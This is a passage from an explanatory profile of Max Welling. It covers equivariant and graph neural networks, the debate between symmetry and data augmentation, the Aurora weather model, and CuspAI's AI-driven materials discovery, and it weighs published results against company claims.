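Here K(v) holds the filter's weights at position v, g is a change of reference direction, and ρ and ρ′ are the matching shuffles of the input and output numbers. The equation means that turning the filter must have the same effect as shuffling its input and output numbers.

For their experiments they replaced the sphere with an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces. Its surface unfolds into five flat pieces of four triangles each, and a fast ordinary convolution is enough on each piece. Where a filter reaches across a seam, the program copies pixels from the neighbouring piece. If the two pieces have different reference directions, it also reorders each copied pixel's six numbers.

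The geometry is the same as in Welling's thesis. An icosahedron is flat except at its 12 corners, where five triangles meet instead of six. Each corner is therefore the tip of a cone with 60 degrees missing, like the space around a particle with Gm = 1/24. An arrow carried once around the corner comes back turned by 60 degrees.

In the best-known test, the network had to label each point on the globe in simulated climate data as part of a tropical cyclone, part of an atmospheric river (a long band of moist air) or background. Its accuracy averaged 97.7 percent across the three classes. A method designed for spheres had reached 94.67 percent, and an ordinary convolutional network 78.67 percent. For cyclones alone, the figures were 97.9, 94 and 74 percent.

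Cohen and colleagues preferred mean average precision, a better measure than accuracy for this task, and their network scored 0.759 out of 1. A simpler version that discarded directions after each layer scored 0.686, although its accuracy was almost as high, at 97.5 percent. They had no mean average precision scores for the two earlier methods, so the size of the improvement over those methods is less certain than the accuracies suggest.

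Welling told Quanta Magazine that the theory was "a fairly definitive answer" to the problem of deep learning on curved surfaces. It covers any surface in principle, but users have to know the shape of the data beforehand. Cohen pointed out that the networks do not learn symmetries on their own.

### Graph convolutional networks

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as scientific papers joined by citations. Its symmetry is that the nodes can be numbered in any order. Renumbering the papers should change only the numbering of a neural network's output.

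Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, proposed a simple layer with this property:

H′ = σ(D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) H W)

H contains a row of numbers for each node, and H′ contains the updated rows. A records which nodes are linked, with every node also linked to itself. D contains each node's number of links, W contains the weights, and σ is a non-linear step that sets negative numbers to zero. The formula thus adds each node's numbers to those of its neighbours. Numbers passed along a link between nodes with d and e links are multiplied by 1/√(de), which stops well-connected nodes from dominating the sums.

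For example, a chain of three nodes, A–B–C, might have the values 1, 0 and 0, with W equal to 1. Counting each node's link to itself, A, B and C have two, three and two links. In the first layer, A keeps 1/√(2×2) = 0.5 of its own value, B receives 1/√(2×3) = 0.41 from A, and C stays at 0 because its only neighbour had the value 0. A second layer gives C a value of 0.41 × 0.41 = 0.17, so information from A has travelled two steps.

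Kipf and Welling tested a two-layer network on three collections of scientific papers. The network classified each paper by subject, using its words and citations. They gave it the correct answer for only 20 papers per subject. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test papers that each method classified correctly.

| Collection | Words only | Best earlier method | Graph convolutional network |
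|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 46.5 | 69.1 | 70.3 |
| Cora | 55.1 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| Pubmed | 71.4 | 77.2 | 79.0 |

The citations help a great deal. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) made a similar comparison and reported 79.8 percent with the graph and 55.9 percent without it. The improvement over earlier methods is smaller, and is large only on Cora. The method also trained faster, taking four seconds on Cora compared with 13 for its closest rival.

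These results came from datasets that are tiny by present standards (Cora has 2,708 papers). The original design worked best with two or three layers and became hard to train with more than seven. It also needed the whole graph in memory and had no natural way to use information about the links themselves. Among later methods, graph attention networks learn how much weight to give each neighbour, others train on samples of a large graph, and graph transformers let distant nodes exchange information directly. For molecules, researchers turned to networks that also use the distances and directions between atoms. In many of these successors, nodes still collect information from their neighbours layer by layer.

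### Built-in symmetry or more data

A much simpler way to make a network recognise rotated objects is data augmentation, which adds rotated copies of the pictures to the training data and requires no special layers. Many researchers also believe in a "bitter lesson", that general methods with more data and computation eventually overtake methods with built-in knowledge. If they are right, networks like Cohen's are a temporary fix for small datasets.

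In an early experiment, Cohen and colleagues projected handwritten digits onto the icosahedron and rotated them at random. An ordinary network trained only on unrotated digits classified 16.2 percent of the rotated ones correctly. After training on 60 rotated copies of each digit, it reached 94.19 percent, so this augmentation eliminated most of the errors. With the same augmentation, the gauge-equivariant network reached 99.31 percent, making about an eighth as many errors. Without augmentation it reached only 69.99 percent, because it is exactly equivariant only for the 60 rotations that map an icosahedron onto itself.

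On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Cohen and Welling found that building in quarter turns and reflections cut the error of a 44-layer network from 9.45 to 6.46 percent. When they added mirrored and slightly shifted copies to the data, the same change cut the error from 5.61 to 4.94 percent, an advantage of less than one percentage point instead of three. Even that advantage is a bit surprising, since objects in photographs mostly stand upright. On upright digits, *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* reports an error of 0.91 percent for the ordinary network and 0.99 percent with four orientations, so the extra symmetry brought no benefit.

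Protein folding is a more serious challenge, because Welling cites it as a success related to symmetry. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, had rotational symmetry built into the part that places the atoms. For AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, the developers dropped this and trained on randomly rotated copies instead, and the new program was more accurate on many tasks. They also changed much else, so the improvement may have other causes, but AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading system can do without built-in symmetry.

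In the Latent Space interview, recorded before his April 2026 conference talk, Welling conceded that augmentation sometimes works better. He said this happens because constraints on the weights complicate the search for good ones, so training can get stuck in a worse solution. He added that a symmetry that is not quite right limits what the network can achieve. He said researchers were still making contradictory claims about which approach is better, depending on the application and the amount of data.

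Welling replied that augmentation is never exact, because covering every angle would take infinitely many copies. If you know that a symmetry holds, he said, "it's hard to imagine there isn't a way to actually leverage it". This is a plausible reason to expect better methods in future, but it doesn't show that current ones are worth using. The case for building in symmetry is strongest where data are scarce or where a wrong answer for a rotated input is unacceptable. Risi Kondor, a former physicist who studies these networks, told Quanta Magazine that one can live with a program that is worse at recognising upside-down cats, but that respecting the symmetries is essential in physics.

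### Spontaneous symmetry breaking

Welling's recent work uses symmetry for a different purpose. *Spontaneous symmetry breaking and Goldstone modes for deep information propagation* (Iqbal, Keller and colleagues, 2026), on which he is the last of five authors, uses symmetry inside the network to carry information through many layers, and the data need not have any symmetry.

The idea again comes from physics. A pencil balanced on its tip could fall in any direction, but it has to fall in one. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking: the laws are the same in all directions, but the actual state is not. In a magnet, for example, the atoms' magnetic moments line up in one direction out of many equally possible ones. A gradual change in that direction takes very little energy, so it can travel a long way as a wave, called a Goldstone mode.

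In the simplest of the new networks, each unit holds an arrow in a plane instead of a single number. Every internal layer is equivariant, so turning all the input arrows by 40 degrees turns all the output arrows by 40 degrees, however many layers lie in between. This angle can carry information as long as the arrows don't shrink to zero length along the way.

Whether the arrows shrink depends on σ, the spread of the random weights at the start of training. Each layer multiplies the average squared length of short arrows by about σ². If σ is 0.9, the factor is 0.81, and after 100 layers the average squared length is less than a billionth of its original value. If σ is above 1, the arrows settle at a stable length, and the symmetry is broken in the physicists' sense.

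Iqbal and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with networks of 100 layers. Networks this deep normally need aids such as skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, or normalisation, which rescales the numbers. The equivariant networks began to train without either just as σ passed 1. Comparable networks without the symmetry trained poorly. A version with four-dimensional arrows did not get worse as the number of layers grew.

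They also tested memory in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. One task was to repeat ten symbols after a delay of up to 100 steps. The equivariant version of a standard network solved it more often than the ordinary version, with about 6,000 trainable numbers instead of 15,000. With delays of up to 200 steps, only the equivariant version ever succeeded. The equivariant networks also did better at recognising digits from 784 pixels shown one by one in scrambled order, although they did not beat the best specialised models.

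The comparisons are careful, but Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks are simple. Welling went much further in the abstract for a June 2026 talk in AMOLF's *General Colloquium Series*, where he argued that spontaneous symmetry breaking "may be at the root of modern AI" and may help networks to reason. The experiments offer little support for this so far. Iqbal and colleagues showed that a deliberately built-in symmetry can help small networks, but they did not look for broken symmetries in any large language model.

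## Searching for new materials: Microsoft, CuspAI and views on AI

### Microsoft and the Aurora weather model

For much of his career, Welling used ideas from physics to improve machine learning. At Microsoft he instead helped lead research on applying AI to scientific discovery, according to Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investment fund. He worked in the Amsterdam part of AI4Science, a group that Microsoft set up in 2022 with teams in Britain, China and the Netherlands.

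One of the projects was Aurora, a neural network with 1.3 billion weights that forecasts the weather. Conventional weather models solve the equations of moving air on a grid, while Aurora learned from more than a million hours of weather and climate data. An encoder combines the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier into one three-dimensional grid of numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, predicts the grid's values six hours later, and a decoder turns them back into temperatures, winds and pressures. Repeating this process forty times produces a ten-day forecast.

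The team then fine-tuned Aurora, training it further on smaller datasets for particular tasks. They reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it beat operational forecasts of air pollution, ocean waves and the tracks of tropical cyclones, using a small fraction of the computing power. Welling singled out air pollution in a September 2025 interview with World Summit AI, a conference organiser. Detailed pollution data are much scarcer than weather data, but a network that has already learned how air moves has less to learn. Welling's next project uses the same approach for chemistry, with general models that need fine-tuning for each new class of materials.

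### The climate motive

In 2024 Welling founded CuspAI with Chad Edwards, a British chemist who had led the commercial side of the quantum computing company Cambridge Quantum. CuspAI has its headquarters in Cambridge. That year Welling told Innovation Origins that he spent four days a week on CuspAI and one at the university.

Welling thought that politics was struggling to solve climate change, and wanted to work on it through technology instead. In the Latent Space interview published in February 2026, he said that to stay within two degrees of warming, the world would have to cut emissions to zero by 2050 and then, for another 50 to 100 years, remove carbon dioxide from the air at about half the current rate of emissions. Emissions are now roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so this means removing about 20 billion tonnes a year, or 1,000 billion tonnes over 50 years.

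The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives much lower figures. In the pathways in its 2022 report that are likely to keep warming below two degrees, net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero in the early 2070s. Net removal from then until 2100 is typically about 40 billion tonnes, but ranges from 0 to 290 billion. Total removal is larger because some of it offsets continuing emissions. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air remove between 0 and 250 billion tonnes by 2100, depending on the pathway. Welling is right that the world will probably need removal on a huge scale, but his figure is several times too high for a two-degree target. Reaching zero emissions by his earlier date should also reduce the amount of removal needed.

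Welling told World Summit AI that some estimates put the cost of carbon capture at $800 per tonne. At that price, removing even one billion tonnes a year would cost $800 billion, which is reason enough to look for better materials.

### Investors and partners

CuspAI has announced three rounds of funding. CuspAI (2026) gives details of the first two in its company posts. Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised the lead investors, describes the third in *Latham Advises Kleiner Perkins and NEA on CuspAI's US$450 Million Series B* (2026). The 2025 valuation comes from a single unnamed source who spoke to Fortune (2025).

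| Date | Amount | Lead investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | $30 million | Hoxton Ventures | Not announced |
| September 2025 | Over $100 million | New Enterprise Associates (NEA), Temasek | $520 million |
| July 2026 | $450 million | Kleiner Perkins, NEA | $2.6 billion |

The three rounds add up to at least $580 million, while CuspAI puts the total at over $650 million on its website, *Join the materials discovery revolution*. The investors in the latest round include Jeff Bezos's investment fund, Sovereign AI and the Dutch state investor Invest-NL. Geoffrey Hinton, with whom Welling worked as a postdoc, advises the company.

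On 20 July 2026, CuspAI launched the AI Materials Foundry, a network of more than 45 companies and research organisations. Dina (2026) reports in *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push* that Nvidia supplies computing power and Meta supplies a model for simulating atoms. The University of Amsterdam is one of the network's laboratories. According to the press release, published by North American Clean Energy as *CuspAI Launches 'AI Materials Foundry' a Global Network to Accelerate Breakthrough Discoveries*, CuspAI has exclusive rights to train AI on two major databases of crystal structures.

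The impressive list of partners is weak evidence that the technology works, because Nvidia, Samsung and Hyundai had already invested in CuspAI and had their own reasons to support it. The list also shows how far the company has moved beyond its original aim. In 2024 Innovation Origins described CuspAI's mission as finding materials to combat greenhouse gases, but many of the Foundry's members make computer chips or chipmaking equipment. Welling told Latent Space that chips are a materials problem too, because manufacturers have more or less reached the limit of how small they can make a chip's parts.

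### From a generated structure to a laboratory sample

Welling describes the platform as a search engine for materials. A customer specifies the properties they want, a generative model proposes candidates, and a series of increasingly expensive tests removes most of them. He told Latent Space that the design was "not rocket science" and that the hard parts were building it and getting the data. CuspAI has not published its generative models, but open research shows how each step can work.

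Suppose a customer wants a metal-organic framework (MOF) that captures carbon dioxide from air. A MOF is a porous crystal of metal nodes joined by organic linkers, and its pores can hold gas molecules. Carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.04 percent of air, so the MOF must bind it in preference to water, nitrogen and oxygen. It must also release the carbon dioxide without much heat.

The first step is to generate a structure. *The Rise of Generative AI for Metal-Organic Framework Design and Synthesis* (Duan, Nandy and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, a variational autoencoder trained on MOFs. Its encoder turns each MOF's nodes, linkers and connection pattern into a list of latent variables. Another network predicts carbon dioxide uptake from these variables. The program can then move through the latent space towards higher predicted uptake and decode the result into a new MOF. About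 61.5 percent of randomly chosen points decode into chemically valid structures.

Next, a program can quickly filter out candidates with free-floating atoms, impossible bonds, or pores too narrow for the gas. CuspAI adds filters as it discovers failures. Welling gave the example of a porous material that turned out to collapse "if you shake it a bit", after which the team would add a test for stability.

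The survivors go to a machine-learned force field, a neural network that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. The program uses it to calculate how strongly the MOF binds a gas molecule:

E(binding) = E(MOF with gas) − E(empty MOF) − E(gas)

A negative value means that the gas binds. The program tries many positions for the molecule and averages exp(−E/kT), where kT is 0.026 electronvolts (eV) at room temperature. At low pressure, the amount of gas in the pores is proportional to this average. Because E is in the exponent, small errors in it have large effects. If the force field makes the binding 0.1 eV too strong at every position, the predicted uptake is almost 50 times too high.

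For this reason, the few best candidates are then evaluated with density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate quantum method for calculating the properties of molecules and materials. DFT is much slower than the force field but usually more reliable. Where the two disagree, the DFT calculations can serve as training data.

Finally, chemists try to make the MOF. They can check its structure with X-rays and measure how much gas it takes up. If it absorbs less carbon dioxide than predicted, the result goes back into the models and changes the next set of candidates. CuspAI says it chooses experiments by how much they should reduce the system's uncertainty. According to the press release, a software agent called MIRA now coordinates the steps, plans how to synthesise a candidate and sends the work to a suitable laboratory.

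Welling calls the laboratory a "physics processing unit". When a chemist lets a gas flow into a real crystal, nature in effect computes how all the electrons and atoms behave, without DFT's approximations. An experiment is therefore a very accurate but slow calculation, and the platform can request one whenever the answer justifies running it. Welling contrasted this with CuspAI's practice so far of leaving experiments until the end.

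The idea helps in deciding how to divide a budget between computers and laboratories, but it fits failed experiments less well. A calculation at least concerns the structure the chemist specified, while a failed synthesis may produce a different crystal or none, and somebody has to find out why. Welling acknowledged that this computer is bulky and "a bit hard to program".

### What CuspAI has published

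The most substantial scientific publication is a dataset for capturing carbon dioxide from air. Sriram, Brabson and colleagues (2025) released nearly 60 million DFT calculations for about 15,000 MOFs in *An open dataset of gas adsorption in deformable metal-organic frameworks*. Welling and four CuspAI colleagues are among the 16 authors, and most of the others work at Meta or American research institutions. The project began before CuspAI existed. Sriram, Choi and colleagues (2023) had already released 38 million calculations for 8,400 MOFs in *The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery*.

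The new version adds nitrogen and oxygen to carbon dioxide and water, and corrects errors in the old one, most importantly in the energy of the empty MOF. A gas molecule can push a framework into a new shape that remains more stable after the molecule has left. If the calculation uses the old, less stable shape as the empty MOF, it counts energy released by the framework as part of the gas's binding energy. For example, a binding energy of −0.40 eV becomes −0.25 eV if the new shape is 0.15 eV lower in energy. The corrections always made the calculated binding weaker, by a median of more than 0.1 eV, so many materials in the earlier dataset had looked better than they were.

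Sriram and colleagues also warned that their DFT method is unreliable near some metal sites, particularly for oxygen. The force fields they trained on the data are equivariant networks of the kind that Welling and Taco Cohen pioneered. Cohen also helped develop UMA, the Meta model that the Foundry uses. Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (*UMA*, 2025) trained the model partly on 29 million of these DFT calculations.

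In April 2026 CuspAI released kUPS, a free program for simulating molecules. Researchers often need one program to follow how atoms move and another to calculate how much gas a material absorbs. In kUPS, every operation takes the current state of the simulation and a random number key, and returns the next state. Users can therefore combine operations freely and reproduce a simulation exactly by replaying the same keys.

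In CuspAI's test on a MOF, kUPS simulated atomic motion 1.8 times as fast as the standard tool, and carbon dioxide uptake 49 times as fast as RASPA, the most widely used program for that task. Much of the second speedup comes from the hardware, since kUPS ran on a graphics chip and RASPA on a single core of an ordinary processor. The speedup is still useful in practice because RASPA could not use the graphics chip.

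CuspAI's best-documented commercial project is with Kemira, a Finnish chemicals company that wants to remove PFAS from water. These are fluorine compounds known as "forever chemicals" because they hardly break down. Kemira announced in *New AI-Designed Materials Show Promising Potential to Remove "Forever Chemicals"* (2026) that a search that would normally take years had taken six months. The search space contained about 300 trillion possible materials. The project produced over 5,000 new designs with predicted properties, and the partners chose about 20 for further development.

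WaterWorld reported that the project "evaluated" the 300 trillion structures. It can't have simulated each one, since that would have required about 19 million simulations per second for six months. The models must have ruled out most of the space without assessing each material individually. In July the Foundry press release called the 20 candidates "validated" but added that they were for further testing and validation. Kemira's chief executive, Antti Salminen, was more careful, describing "a credible path" to a product, Chemical Engineering reported.

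CuspAI reported in December 2025 that SkyVault, a carbon capture project, had gone from design to synthesis and experimental validation in six months. The company gave no measurements, so outsiders cannot compare the materials with existing ones. Its announcements up to July 2026 describe candidates and tests, but no material in commercial use.

### Doubts about AI-designed materials

Other AI projects give reasons for caution. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 new inorganic materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues examined the results and concluded that none of the materials was new. The software had predicted ordered crystals, but about two thirds of the products were probably known compounds with the same elements in a less ordered arrangement.

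A more common problem with MOFs is that nobody makes the proposed materials. Duan and colleagues describe a project that generated about 120,000 MOFs for carbon capture, but nobody had made any of them in a laboratory when they wrote. Real MOFs can also collapse when chemists remove the solvent left in the pores after synthesis.

*Mofasa* (2025), by Šimkus, Christensen and colleagues at the company Orbital, gives unusually detailed figures for a rival generative model. The researchers have no connection with CuspAI. Between 53 and 62 percent of the generated MOFs passed a set of structural checks, depending on the training data and whether the team adjusted the structures afterwards, compared with 16 percent for the best earlier model of the same type. The checks are imperfect, since only 80 percent of the MOFs in the main training database passed them. In a separate test of 1,000 generated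 MOFs, 4.7 percent expanded so rapidly that the simulation failed. Most of the others kept roughly the same volume, but the simulations covered only 50 trillionths of a second and can't show whether anyone could make the materials.

CuspAI's supporters reply that it designs for what a laboratory can build. Coyne (2026), in *CuspAI*, makes this argument for Kleiner Perkins, which has a large financial interest in the company. Dina's *CuspAI* (2026) describes its models as "synthesis-aware", meaning that they propose only materials that somebody can manufacture. This would address the right problem, and it is possible in principle, since Duan and colleagues report that chemists made a zinc-based MOF proposed by a diffusion model and confirmed it with X-rays and gas measurements. But CuspAI has not published the numbers needed to judge its claim: how many of its proposed materials chemists tried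 to make, how many attempts worked, and how well the products performed.

### Welling on automation and AI's dangers

Welling is more cautious about automation than CuspAI's publicity might suggest. He told Latent Space that the company first builds separate tools, which chemists combine by hand, and then automates one piece at a time. He expects the platform to return a list of materials from which a chemist will still choose. He does not expect a "completely dark lab", where one closes the door and waits for a discovery, for a long time. Bringing a material into use is complicated, and each new class of material needs different equipment and retrained models. He doubted that "in the next five years" anyone could automate away the work of people who had done this all their lives. He hopes for a breakthrough material before full automation, as proof that the approach works.

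Welling avoids the term "super intelligence", which is popular in the industry, "because I don't quite know what it means", he said, adding that he did not want to oversell the technology. He was less consistent about investment. He called a $6.2 billion funding round for a Jeff Bezos startup "insane" and said that "we are creating a new bubble here", but later in the same interview he said that a real breakthrough would show people that the field was not a bubble. Bezos's fund invested in CuspAI a few months later.

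Welling's statements about AI's dangers are brief. In *Generative AI* (Welling, 2023), a set of Dutch slides from October 2023, he called ChatGPT a "game changer" and rejected the view that it was only a statistical parrot. He wrote that banning everything and regulating nothing would both be bad for the Netherlands, and that the government should regulate applications according to their risk. Because the dangers are hard to foresee, he proposed a rapid response team.

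When World Summit AI asked Welling in September 2025 for a nightmare scenario, he first raised dual use, the risk that a tool for designing medicines or materials could also serve harmful purposes. This risk applies directly to his own company. He said developers had a responsibility to inform decision-makers about it. He also warned that people could use AI to manipulate society or threaten democracy, and called for more transparent systems and greater public awareness. He thought data centres could not keep growing at the current rate because they would use too much energy. Asked when artificial general intelligence would arrive, he gave no date and said people could still choose what kind of future to build.

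In that interview, he also said it was "not unthinkable" that new materials would make energy practically free and end shortages of food and water in the coming decades. On 16 November 2026, *Max Welling over AI, CuspAI en de parallellen tussen AI en quantumfysica* (Baijens, 2026) announced an interview about AI's opportunities and dangers, in which Welling said, "We are in the middle of a revolution."
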